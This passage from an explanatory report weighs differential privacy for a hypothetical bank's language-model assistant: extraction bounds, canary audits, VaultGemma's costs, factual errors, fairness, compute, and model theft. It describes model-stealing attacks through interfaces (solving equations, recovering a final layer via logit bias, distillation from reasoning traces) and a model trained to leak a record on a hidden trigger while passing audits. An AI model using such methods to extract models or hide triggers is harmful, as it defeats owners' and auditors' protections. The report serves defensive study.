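However, a million tokens is very little for the bank, which releases 100 million a day if its answers average 100 tokens. For an attacker who could collect every answer, the same formula gives a limit of 61% after one day, about 83% after ten, and no limit after 30. A smaller budget per token would last longer, and accuracy hardly changed across the budgets in the study, but the guarantee would still weaken with use. DP-SGD's guarantee does not weaken when the model gives more answers or when its weights are stolen.

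One of their experiments shows another weakness. An attacker could not tell whether the real version had trained on a planted secret, but the system released the secret about equally often either way. This satisfies a guarantee about membership but does not protect a customer whose phone number the system releases. The objection to DP-SGD is therefore most persuasive for a service that answers few questions, keeps its weights private, and has operators who worry mainly about membership inference.

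### Secrets that are easy to guess or widely shared

Differential privacy limits how much one record can raise the chance of a leak. How likely the leak then is depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the secret anyway. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a precise version of this limit. Let κ be the attacker's chance of naming the secret within an allowed number of guesses, without help from the customer's record. With δ = 0, private training can raise this chance to at most e^ε × κ, or to 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ) if that is lower. The attacker may send any number of prompts, as long as the final list of guesses stays within the allowance. For one guess and ε = 8:

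| Secret | Chance of guessing it anyway | Highest chance after private training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine unknown digits of a phone number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| A four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| Which of 20 branches a customer uses | 5% | 99.97% |

The same ε that protects a phone number very well therefore provides almost no guarantee for the name of a branch.

Because κ includes everything the attacker could learn from the rest of the training data, the guarantee for one record gives almost no protection to facts repeated in other records. If forty tenants each gave the bank the same landlord's phone number, removing one tenant's message would leave 39 copies, and the number would still be easy to obtain.

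Making the customer the unit of privacy protects a person who sends many messages, but it doesn't protect the landlord, because forty different people sent his number. The bank would have to find and remove such details before training.

*Beyond Indistinguishability*, by Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), argues that differential privacy does not bound extraction. This is compatible with the findings above, despite the apparent contradiction, because its counterexamples involve secrets that are easy to guess, as Che and colleagues show. The argument relies on text that was likely to appear anyway. For example, a model trained with differential privacy may well produce "we regret that we cannot extend your overdraft" word for word, because thousands of letters contain that sentence. Differential privacy is therefore much more useful to the bank's customers, for whom the hard-to-guess details matter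 most, than to a publisher worried about a famous book.

### Auditing with planted secrets

Privacy auditors often add canaries, which are invented or set-aside secrets, to the training data and later try to recover them. In their tests with email addresses and phone numbers, Noor and colleagues used 800 canaries, adding each one 1 to 50 times, and kept 1,000 similar secrets out of training for comparison.

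They trained four small models in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. Some of the clearest differences were:

| Model | Copies of each secret | Revealed after normal training | With clipping only | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
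| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | About 45% | 0% |

Clipping without noise reduced leakage in some models but increased it in Gemma-3-1B, so the bank cannot rely on clipping alone. With DP-SGD, the attack recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts, and sampling ten responses per secret also recovered none.

The experiment and the mathematical guarantee complement each other. For secrets that appeared once, the experiment made 600 attempts on each model. Zero successes in 600 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, or 500 of the bank's customers. The guarantee is much tighter for these secrets, limiting the risk for a random phone number to about one in 100,000 at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For secrets that appeared 50 times, group privacy raises ε to 250 and the guarantee becomes meaningless, so the experiment is the only evidence of protection.

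Audits are much less useful for choosing ε. Noor and colleagues also tried ε = 3 and ε = 8, and again extracted nothing. In a small test on synthetic medical records, Mivule (2026, *LLM-CEG*) found that DP-SGD cut the advantage of a membership inference attack by 71.5%, with little difference between ε = 0.5, 2 and 8. These attacks may be too weak to exploit the looser guarantees, so the results are a poor reason to choose the largest ε.

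An audit can't prove a privacy claim, and it can disprove one only if the canaries are hard to guess. If an auditor planted four-digit codes and recovered a quarter of them on the first guess, the result would still be consistent with ε = 8, as the table of secrets shows.

A dishonest trainer can also defeat some audits. Che and colleagues built a model that released a planted record word for word when given one special prompt, while tests based on the model's loss detected nothing wrong. Those tests measure only the probabilities the model gives to the record's own words, so they miss a leak that begins with unrelated words. The trick requires control over the training run, so it is a concern mainly for a bank that pays another company to fine-tune its model.

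### Counting the queries an attack needs

A test that sends one prompt per secret can miss a leak that would appear on the thousandth try. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how many queries the best possible attack would need. An interface is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens.

To estimate b, they run each training text through the model once and record how highly the model ranks each correct next token. An attacker with ideal control of the sampling settings has at most a 1/r chance of producing a token ranked r. If three tokens have ranks 1, 2 and 4, the best chance of producing all three is 1 × 1/2 × 1/4, or one in eight. The attack then takes eight queries on average, so b is 3. Real attackers would do worse, because choosing the ideal settings requires knowing the correct tokens in advance.

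The number of targets also matters. If each of the bank's 100,000 messages contained a passage that took 2³² (about 4.3 billion) queries to extract, an attacker who would accept any one of them might need only 43,000 queries, which is about as many requests as the bank answers in an hour.

When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on company emails, DP-SGD reduced extraction, but lowering ε further brought only modest gains, especially for passages of ten tokens. In a separate test on books with Llama-3.1-8B, they combined instruction tuning with extra training against verbatim copying. This cut the share of passages extractable within 2³² queries from 20% to 0.4%, and limits on the interface further reduced it to 0.03%. The two tests used different models and texts, so they don't show that the other methods work better than DP-SGD. The other methods also offer no guarantee against future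 attacks.

The study also helps explain why membership scores poorly predict which records will leak. Some scores measure how much training improved the model's prediction of a text, while extraction depends on how likely the text is to the trained model. A form letter may be easy to extract even if the bank never trained on that particular copy. Raw loss reflects this likelihood more closely. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, it predicted leaks with an AUC of 0.69, somewhat better than the specialised membership score that was close to chance.

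### Judging a vendor's claim

Near and Darais wrote their guidelines for NIST as a draft of Special Publication 800-226. NIST published the final version, with more precise wording, in March 2025. The final version gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

The draft places ε at the top of a pyramid, above the unit of privacy, the correctness of the software, and the security of the raw data. A weakness at one level undermines everything above it. If someone steals the original messages, for example, the noise in the model no longer protects anyone. The draft considers ε up to 1 strong in most cases and notes that many deployments use values up to 20, where the protection is less certain. It recommends well-tested software libraries over custom code, because mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice.

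Near and Darais argue that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε. They suggest a practical test in which the bank writes down two situations that an attacker might want to tell apart, such as a customer who never mentioned debt and one who mentioned it in twenty messages. If changing one unit of data can't turn the first situation into the second, the stated ε doesn't apply directly to that harm. For example, a monthly limit on each customer's messages would protect what a customer wrote in March but not a habit that continues all year.

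Text is especially difficult to protect because one person's message may describe another person. If a customer writes about her former husband's debts, a guarantee that covers everything one customer writes protects her messages, but other people's messages may also mention him.

The choice of δ can make a guarantee look better than it is. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee of ρ = 0.1 can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They advise vendors to publish the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion.

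If a vendor tells the bank that its model has "ε = 4", the bank should ask:

1. Does the guarantee cover a sequence of tokens, a message or everything from one customer? If it covers a message, how many messages can one customer contribute?
2. What is δ, and what were the original parameters before conversion to ε?
3. Did the software draw its batches in the way the privacy calculation assumes?
4. Which data went through private training? Does ε include trial runs and earlier models trained on the same messages?
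5. What did the vendor do about phone numbers, addresses and other details that appear in many customers' messages?
6. Who could see the raw messages, and where are they now?
7. Does the guarantee weaken as the system answers more questions?
8. Which software library did the vendor use, and who has checked it?
9. If there was an audit, how many canaries did it use, how hard were they to guess, how often did each appear, and how many attempts did the attacker make?

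## What differential privacy costs in accuracy, factual reliability and computation

Before the bank asks a vendor for a smaller ε, it needs to know how much the extra noise will degrade the model. This depends on the task, the amount of data and the computing power available. Training a language model privately from scratch is especially demanding, and Google has documented one attempt in detail.

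### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model with fully private pre-training. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), gives the main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Size | 1 billion parameters |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web pages, code and science articles |
| Unit of privacy | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
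| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Updates | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.61 |

The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The protection for a repeated document is therefore weaker than ε = 2.

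Google tested for memorisation in the usual way, prompting the private model with 50-token openings from about a million training passages. The model produced no exact copies and no near-copies, defined as text differing from the original by at most 10%. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some of its training text.

Training VaultGemma with differential privacy made it much less capable. The table compares its scores, in percentages, with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

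| Test | Random guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
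| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia without answer options) | About 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by 13 points on ARC-Challenge and 9 on HellaSwag. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 was trained on a different mixture of data. That gap is widest on TriviaQA, the benchmark that depends most on remembering individual facts.

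In its model card, Google suggests fine-tuning VaultGemma on sensitive data in fields such as finance. A bank that did this would also be limited by the model's maximum input of 1,024 tokens, which would have to hold the standing instructions, the account details and the customer's question. Google chose short sequences so that it could use the saved computation for larger batches.

### Why a larger ε soon stops helping

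Google planned VaultGemma's training run with scaling laws, which use the results of many smaller runs to predict how well a larger one will perform. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and without noise. They predicted the loss from the model's size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio. This ratio, the noise multiplier σ divided by the batch size, measures how much noise remains in the average gradient. For VaultGemma it was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

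A larger ε allows a smaller σ, but each further reduction in σ uses more of the privacy budget than the last. Suppose each batch contains 1% of the data and the noise gives an update an ε of 1 for the messages in that batch. As explained earlier, random sampling reduces the ε for the whole dataset to about 0.017. Halving the noise roughly doubles the ε within the batch, to 2, and more than triples the ε for the whole dataset, to about 0.062. Halving the noise again multiplies the dataset's ε by nearly seven, to about 0.43.

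Once the noise is fairly low, even a much larger ε barely reduces it, so the bank has to spread the noise over a larger batch, which takes more computation. Larger batches also stop helping eventually if ε and the amount of data stay the same, because σ has to rise. More data delays this point because each message is then less likely to enter any given batch. McKenna and colleagues found that raising ε and the batch size together steadily reduced the noise-batch ratio, while raising either alone brought diminishing returns. Raising ε and the amount of data together also eventually brought almost no further benefit if the computing budget stayed fixed.

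VaultGemma seems to have been limited by computation rather than by its privacy budget, ε. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the gains from larger batches start to fade at a batch size of about n√(ε/T), where n is the number of training sequences and T is the number of training steps. For VaultGemma, that is about 57 million sequences, over a hundred times the batch Google used.

Differential privacy also changes the best way to divide computation between model size and training data. McKenna and colleagues found that, with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private one. A good ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 is usually 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for non-private training is 20. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats,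 or about 50,000 per parameter. Its final loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

These results practically rule out private pre-training for the bank. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from about a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. The bank has 100,000 customers, so it should start from a model already trained on English and use its private messages only for fine-tuning. The study did not cover fine-tuning, so its exact ratios may not apply there, but the relationship between ε, batch size and noise still applies.

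### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues found that DP-SGD kept all their planted phone numbers and email addresses hidden. They also measured how it affected the model's performance, including on MNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An assistant needs a similar skill to judge whether "I haven't paid since May" means a customer is in arrears. Random guessing would score about 33%.

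The first run of the test was a controlled experiment in which private and non-private training used the same settings apart from the clipping and noise. The second run used settings that had worked well for each model in validation.

| Model | Same settings, no DP | Same settings, ε = 5 | Chosen settings, no DP | Chosen settings, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 79.5% | 47.2% |
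| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 87.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 59.9% | 36.7% |

With the chosen settings, LLaMA-3.2-1B lost 32 points of accuracy and Gemma-2-2B only 8. Noor and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their results rule out clipping and model size alone as causes. LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, to 80.7%, when they clipped its gradients without adding noise, and Gemma-3-1B, which is about as small as LLaMA, also lost only 8 points. Better settings roughly halved the loss for Gemma-3-1B but did not reduce it for LLaMA.

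A more plausible explanation is that the models had gained different amounts of relevant skill from pre-training. Noise makes new things hard to learn, so a model that can almost do the task before fine-tuning loses less accuracy. VaultGemma fits this explanation because it had the weakest pre-training and scored close to chance after private fine-tuning. Comparing the models' MNLI accuracy before any fine-tuning would test the explanation directly.

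The losses were smaller on AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics. With the chosen settings, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 76.0% and Gemma-2-2B's from 92.6% to 87.2%. The loss from private fine-tuning may therefore be acceptable for a bank that only wants to sort incoming messages.

Raising ε from 3 to 8 improved MNLI accuracy by only 2 points for LLaMA and less than 1 point for Gemma-2-2B, so a larger ε would not have made up LLaMA's loss. Larger batches might have helped more, since the controlled experiment used batches of 64 and the estimate above suggests that gains would have continued up to about 3,000. A well-planned run would therefore probably lose less accuracy than this experiment did.

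### Factual errors

A wrong answer that sounds right can lead a customer to do more harm than an obviously bad one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private training makes such errors more common. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on artificial intelligence (AI) and 231 on science that were too recent for the model to have seen in pre-training. They then gave the model each title and asked it to write the article.

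FactScore, an automated measure, split each generated article into short claims and calculated the percentage that the real article supported. To check older knowledge, Ramesh and colleagues also tested 250 articles that the model had probably seen in pre-training but that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Training | New AI topics | New science topics | Topics from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
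| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |

The losses are small in absolute terms, but they cancel most of the gain from fine-tuning. On the AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points. With ε = 16, less than 1 point of that gain remained, and with ε = 8 the score was slightly lower than before fine-tuning. On the science topics, which overlap more with what the model already knew, about a third of the gain remained. Fine-tuning with DP left the older knowledge largely intact (last column).

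The private runs used much larger batches and more passes over the data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The result for ε = 16 on the AI topics was statistically significant when the researchers counted every article separately, but not when they compared topics.

Human ratings also showed lower factual reliability with DP. Graduate students in computer science checked claims about 30 of the AI topics, comparing the non-private model with the one trained at ε = 16. For the half of the topics with higher FactScores, the average truth rating fell from 0.51 to 0.43 with DP, and the proportion of claims supported by the real article fell from 0.54 to 0.32. For the other half, truth ratings were equally poor for both models, but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The raters often disagreed with the automated checker about whether the source supported a claim, so the direction of the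 FactScore results is more reliable than their exact size.

The private models also repeated the same mistakes. When Ramesh and colleagues asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model correctly called it a model but got its uses wrong. Both private models described it as a video game and gave details such as its two types of enemies. So the bank can't assume an answer is right just because the assistant gives it twice.

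#### Why the errors increase

Ramesh and colleagues counted how many next tokens made up 90% of a model's probability, and found that the number was higher for models trained with differential privacy. These models spread probability more evenly across tokens, so wrong alternatives had a better chance of being chosen.

A flatter distribution does not always produce more errors. If "Friday" is still the most likely token, a model set to favour likely tokens will usually output it. On topics from pre-training, the private and non-private models gave high probability to mostly the same tokens. There was less overlap on the new topics, where some of the probability had apparently moved to wrong answers.

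Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, can miss false claims. It measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text, on average, so lower is better. The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one even though more of their claims were false. This can happen because most tokens contribute to grammar and style, and only a few carry the fact. If the deadline for disputing a payment is Friday, "You can dispute this payment until Monday" is as fluent as the correct sentence, but a customer who relies on it may miss the deadline.

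#### What the bank can do about it

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those repeated 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. But the experiment used only 30 facts, and a small dataset needs far more noise than a large one for the same ε, so the bank should not treat 60 repetitions as a general threshold.

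It is safer to put facts in the assistant's prompt than to teach them through private training. The bank's fees and deadlines are not secret, so the interface can add the relevant rules to the prompt. The bank can then use private fine-tuning mainly to teach the assistant how customers phrase their questions.

Private pre-training carries a greater risk of factual errors. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI topics and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Its science score was about the same as the 39.1% scored by GPT-2, which was released before any of those articles existed.

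### Unequal losses for rare groups

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy much more for some customers than the average shows. Suppose 900 messages in a batch of 1,000 are about cards and three are from people managing a relative's account under a power of attorney. The gradients of the card messages largely reinforce one another, so their sum stands out from the noise added for privacy, but that noise may obscure the gradients of the other three.

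Clipping can contribute to the higher error rates that *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) predicts for under-represented groups. The paper proves bounds for a simple neural network that help explain the effect. Clipping removes more of the signal from groups with larger gradients, and the network learns their distinctive features less well.

Researchers disagree about how much of this inequality is avoidable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a 2019 finding that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for some groups than others, for example more for women than men. Work from 2023 attributed the inequality mainly to developers reusing settings from non-private training. However, that work measured AUC rather than accuracy, and groups with equal AUC can differ in accuracy. A model may rank customers from two groups equally well but still make more wrong decisions about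 one group if it applies the same cut-off to both.

Even good settings can't remove the problem entirely. If only one customer has described a situation, a strong guarantee for that customer prevents the model from learning much about it. The bank should therefore tune the private model separately and then measure its accuracy for each important group.

Accuracy also does not measure bias in the text a model writes. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested social bias in four ways and found that a model's internal probabilities and the text it produced could differ in the bias they showed. Private training alone did not ensure fair outputs, so the bank needs to check the assistant's answers as well.

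### Memory, time and tuning

Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient for a batch, but DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 2 GB at two bytes per number. Storing separate gradients for 64 examples would take about 128 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on a large A100 graphics processor.

Ghost clipping avoids storing a separate gradient for each example. In the simplest case, where a layer processes one token, the gradient's length equals the length of the layer's input multiplied by the length of the error signal that training sends back to it, so the software can calculate it without building the gradient. The software then scales down each example's loss according to the length of its gradient and computes a single combined gradient. According to *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*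 (2026), the extra memory for such layers then grows only with the batch size, rather than with both batch size and model size.

The saving in memory costs time, because the software repeats some calculations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, reduced this repetition by combining the steps and keeping more of the work in the processor's fastest memory. They measured several methods on a medium-sized GPT-2, with four sequences at a time:

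| Method | Memory, compared with ordinary training | Speed, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus (stores each gradient) | 119% | 63% |
| GhostClip | 93% | 57% |
| Book-keeping (BK) | 112% | 67% |
| FlashDP | 100% | 80% |

Opacus ran out of memory on the large version of GPT-2 with the same number of sequences. FlashDP trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters at 90% of the ordinary speed. It clips each layer's gradient separately instead of clipping the gradient as a whole. Wang and colleagues report that this has little effect on accuracy.

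With good software, each training step need not take much longer than usual. Big batches and many passes over the data add more computation. Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, each processing four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, especially with LoRA, because only the small set of added weights needs separate gradients. Ramesh and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one A100 to fine-tune each private version of GPT-J.

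The bank also has to pay for finding good settings. In one comparison, McKenna and colleagues found that a well-chosen configuration matched the best standard one closely in accuracy with a fifth of the computation. It could use over 100 times less computation than a configuration based on non-private practice. Tuning can also make a large difference to accuracy. With ε = 5, VaultGemma scored 47.8% on AG News in Noor and colleagues' controlled experiment and 83.3% with its chosen settings.

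Finding these settings can take many training runs. For VaultGemma's scaling laws, Google tried seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. The bank can reduce the number of runs by first calculating the noise-batch ratio for different batch sizes and values of ε, which requires no training or customer data. It can then test the most promising settings on public or invented messages, so the trials don't use up its privacy budget.

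### Theoretical limits and nearly free privacy

Some of the loss may be unavoidable with DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk give a threshold for the noise multiplier σ below which a worst-case attacker has a large advantage. It applies to Poisson sampling as well as shuffling, up to a constant factor. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially.

Other theoretical work is more encouraging. In *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly the chance of error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. They considered two simplified tasks in which a "language" is a set of valid strings. In identification, an algorithm sees n examples and picks the best-fitting language from a list. In generation, it produces a valid string that was not among the examples.

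For identification, the error under differential privacy falls as fast as the best known non-private rate at any fixed ε. For generation, approximate differential privacy also preserves the non-private rate under fairly mild conditions on δ, but pure differential privacy can slow the improvement and in some cases rules out the exponential rate.

The risk that privacy noise changes an algorithm's decision depends on how many examples would have to change to reverse that decision. If this number is ρ, a suitable private method fails with a probability of roughly e^(−ερ), ignoring a factor for the number of options. Suppose the bank wants to know which of two phrases customers use more often, and 60,000 messages favour one and 40,000 the other. Changing 10,000 messages would produce a tie, so with ε = 1 the chance that noise reverses the result is practically zero. If the decision depends on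 a single message, the chance is about 37%.

One reason these results are compatible with the limit on DP-SGD is that Ertan and van Dijk's limit applies to σ, while accuracy depends on σ divided by the batch size. With 100 updates, their threshold for σ is about 0.33. At that threshold, the noise in each entry of the average gradient is 0.0033 times the clipping length for a batch of 100 messages, and a thousandth of that for a batch of 100,000. With enough data, the required noise can therefore become very small compared with the signal. The results of Li and colleagues describe what happens as the amount of data grows.

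The second reason is that the two analyses concern different algorithms. DP-SGD must protect against an attacker who sees every noisy update, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute their limit to this assumption rather than to the algorithm. Li and colleagues' methods release only a final choice. They also address an idealised task and don't provide a practical way to train a neural network, so their results don't guarantee that the bank can build an accurate private assistant. The results do suggest which patterns will be easier to learn privately. The model can learn how customers usually ask about a blocked card from thousands of messages, but a problem that appears in only three will remain hard to learn.

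## How a model is copied through its interface

A rival can copy a model even if it uses differential privacy, because every answer shows how the model behaves. With enough inputs and their outputs, the rival can calculate the parameters of a simple model exactly. To copy a language model, the rival usually trains another model to imitate its answers.

### Calculating a simple model exactly

Logistic regression is a common method for yes-or-no decisions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a handful of answers can give such a model away. Suppose the bank has an older model that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay, using the applicant's years with the bank (x₁) and number of missed payments (x₂). It calculates

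p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

The bank keeps the parameters w₁, w₂ and β secret, but its interface returns the probability p. Taking the log-odds of p undoes the curve:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each returned probability therefore gives one linear equation. There are three unknowns, so three suitable applications are enough:

| Years with the bank | Missed payments | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
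|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | w₁ + β = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0474 | −3 | w₂ + β = −3 |

The solution is β = −1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. The attacker can now score any applicant without asking the bank. Someone with four years and one missed payment has log-odds of 1, a probability of 73%. The applications have to vary in both inputs. If none of the three applicants had missed a payment, for example, the attacker would learn nothing about w₂. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals protects the model only a little, because the attacker would get −1.95 for w₂ instead of −2 and could reduce the error with more queries.

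Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained target models on public and artificial datasets and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so even if a company paid to train a model on a million records, an attacker could copy it for just as little money.

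Other models take more work to copy. A decision tree sorts inputs through branches, and its confidence score often identifies the branch an input reached. Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed a credit-risk tree with 1,150 queries by changing one feature at a time and watching the score. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, they had to fit the equations numerically. They used 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, and their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. At the same rate, copying a model with a billion parameters would take five billion queries, which is nearly 14 years of the bank's entire traffic.

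Withholding the probabilities makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. The attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when they had only the final decisions, but they still matched several kinds of model on over 99% of possible inputs.

A copy can also make it easier to attack the training data. One target model recognised the faces of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces through the interface would have taken about 800,000 queries, but copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the rest of the attack ran on the attackers' own computer. Because of the post-processing property, the copy keeps any differential privacy guarantee that the original had.

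### Recovering one layer of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract exact information about the weights of commercial language models through their interfaces. The attack recovered the last layer, which turns a list of h internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities.

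The number h, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the scores cannot vary freely. Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and its last layer always makes the third score the sum of the first two. One prompt might give the scores (2, 1, 3) and another (0, 4, 4). An attacker who collects more lists will find that each new one is a weighted sum of these two. The attacker can then infer that the width is two and use the rule connecting the scores to learn about the last layer.

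Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of lists. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model they used as a test, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. They also recovered the layer's weights from the lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

No commercial interface returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let callers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, read their log-probabilities and subtracted the increase.

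| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the experiment and confirmed the widths, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not extract the full layer of either gpt-3.5-turbo model.

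OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, along the lines Carlini and colleagues had suggested. They had suggested, for example, refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker could still use logit bias and work out the scores from which tokens the model chose.

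The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. In the open model LLaMA 65B, the corresponding layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it, because those layers are nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues also consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

### Distilling a language model

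A rival can distil the bank's assistant by fine-tuning an open model on the assistant's responses until the model gives them a high probability. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the assistant, called the teacher, generated the examples.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). If the bank's model gives "blocked" a probability of 50% and "frozen" 30%, such a student learns both numbers from one query. A student that sees only text gets one word per query, and would need to repeat the query about 200 times to estimate the 30% with a typical error of three percentage points. Commercial interfaces don't return the full distribution, so copiers compensate by sending more queries.

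Besides giving answers, a teacher model can supply reasoning traces, grade a student model's work and clean its training data, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS. The rival lender could have its own assistant answer 50,000 questions about overdrafts and ask the bank's assistant to mark the answers.

A student model learns more from reasoning traces than from answers because it has less to infer. Suppose a customer asks on 24 May about a payment made on 14 March, and the assistant replies that the customer can still dispute it. That reply is consistent with a time limit of 75, 90 or 120 days. A trace that counts 71 days and compares them with a limit of 120 gives the exact rule. A summary such as "checked the payment against the time limit" omits the number. The trace may also contain hundreds of tokens for the student to learn from,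 compared with perhaps ten in the answer.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries in coding and defensive security. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding its traces, and the test covered only these two related fields. But copiers also seem to consider traces valuable, since they have gone to some trouble to obtain them.

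#### Capability and behaviour

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of copying. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity if it gives the same output for every input. Solving equations can achieve fidelity, while distillation usually aims for accuracy. The rival's assistant might settle card disputes as well as the bank's but word its answers differently. Or it might copy the behaviour without the capability, picking up the greetings and confident tone of the bank's assistant but getting the deadlines wrong.

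Safeguards are part of a model's behaviour, and a copier can easily leave them out. Someone who wants a good coding model will send coding problems and has little reason to collect examples of the original model refusing dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the copy may then have the original's capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic considers copied models unlikely to keep the safeguards, but it published no tests of this with its accusations. A copier can also add its own safeguards.

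### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

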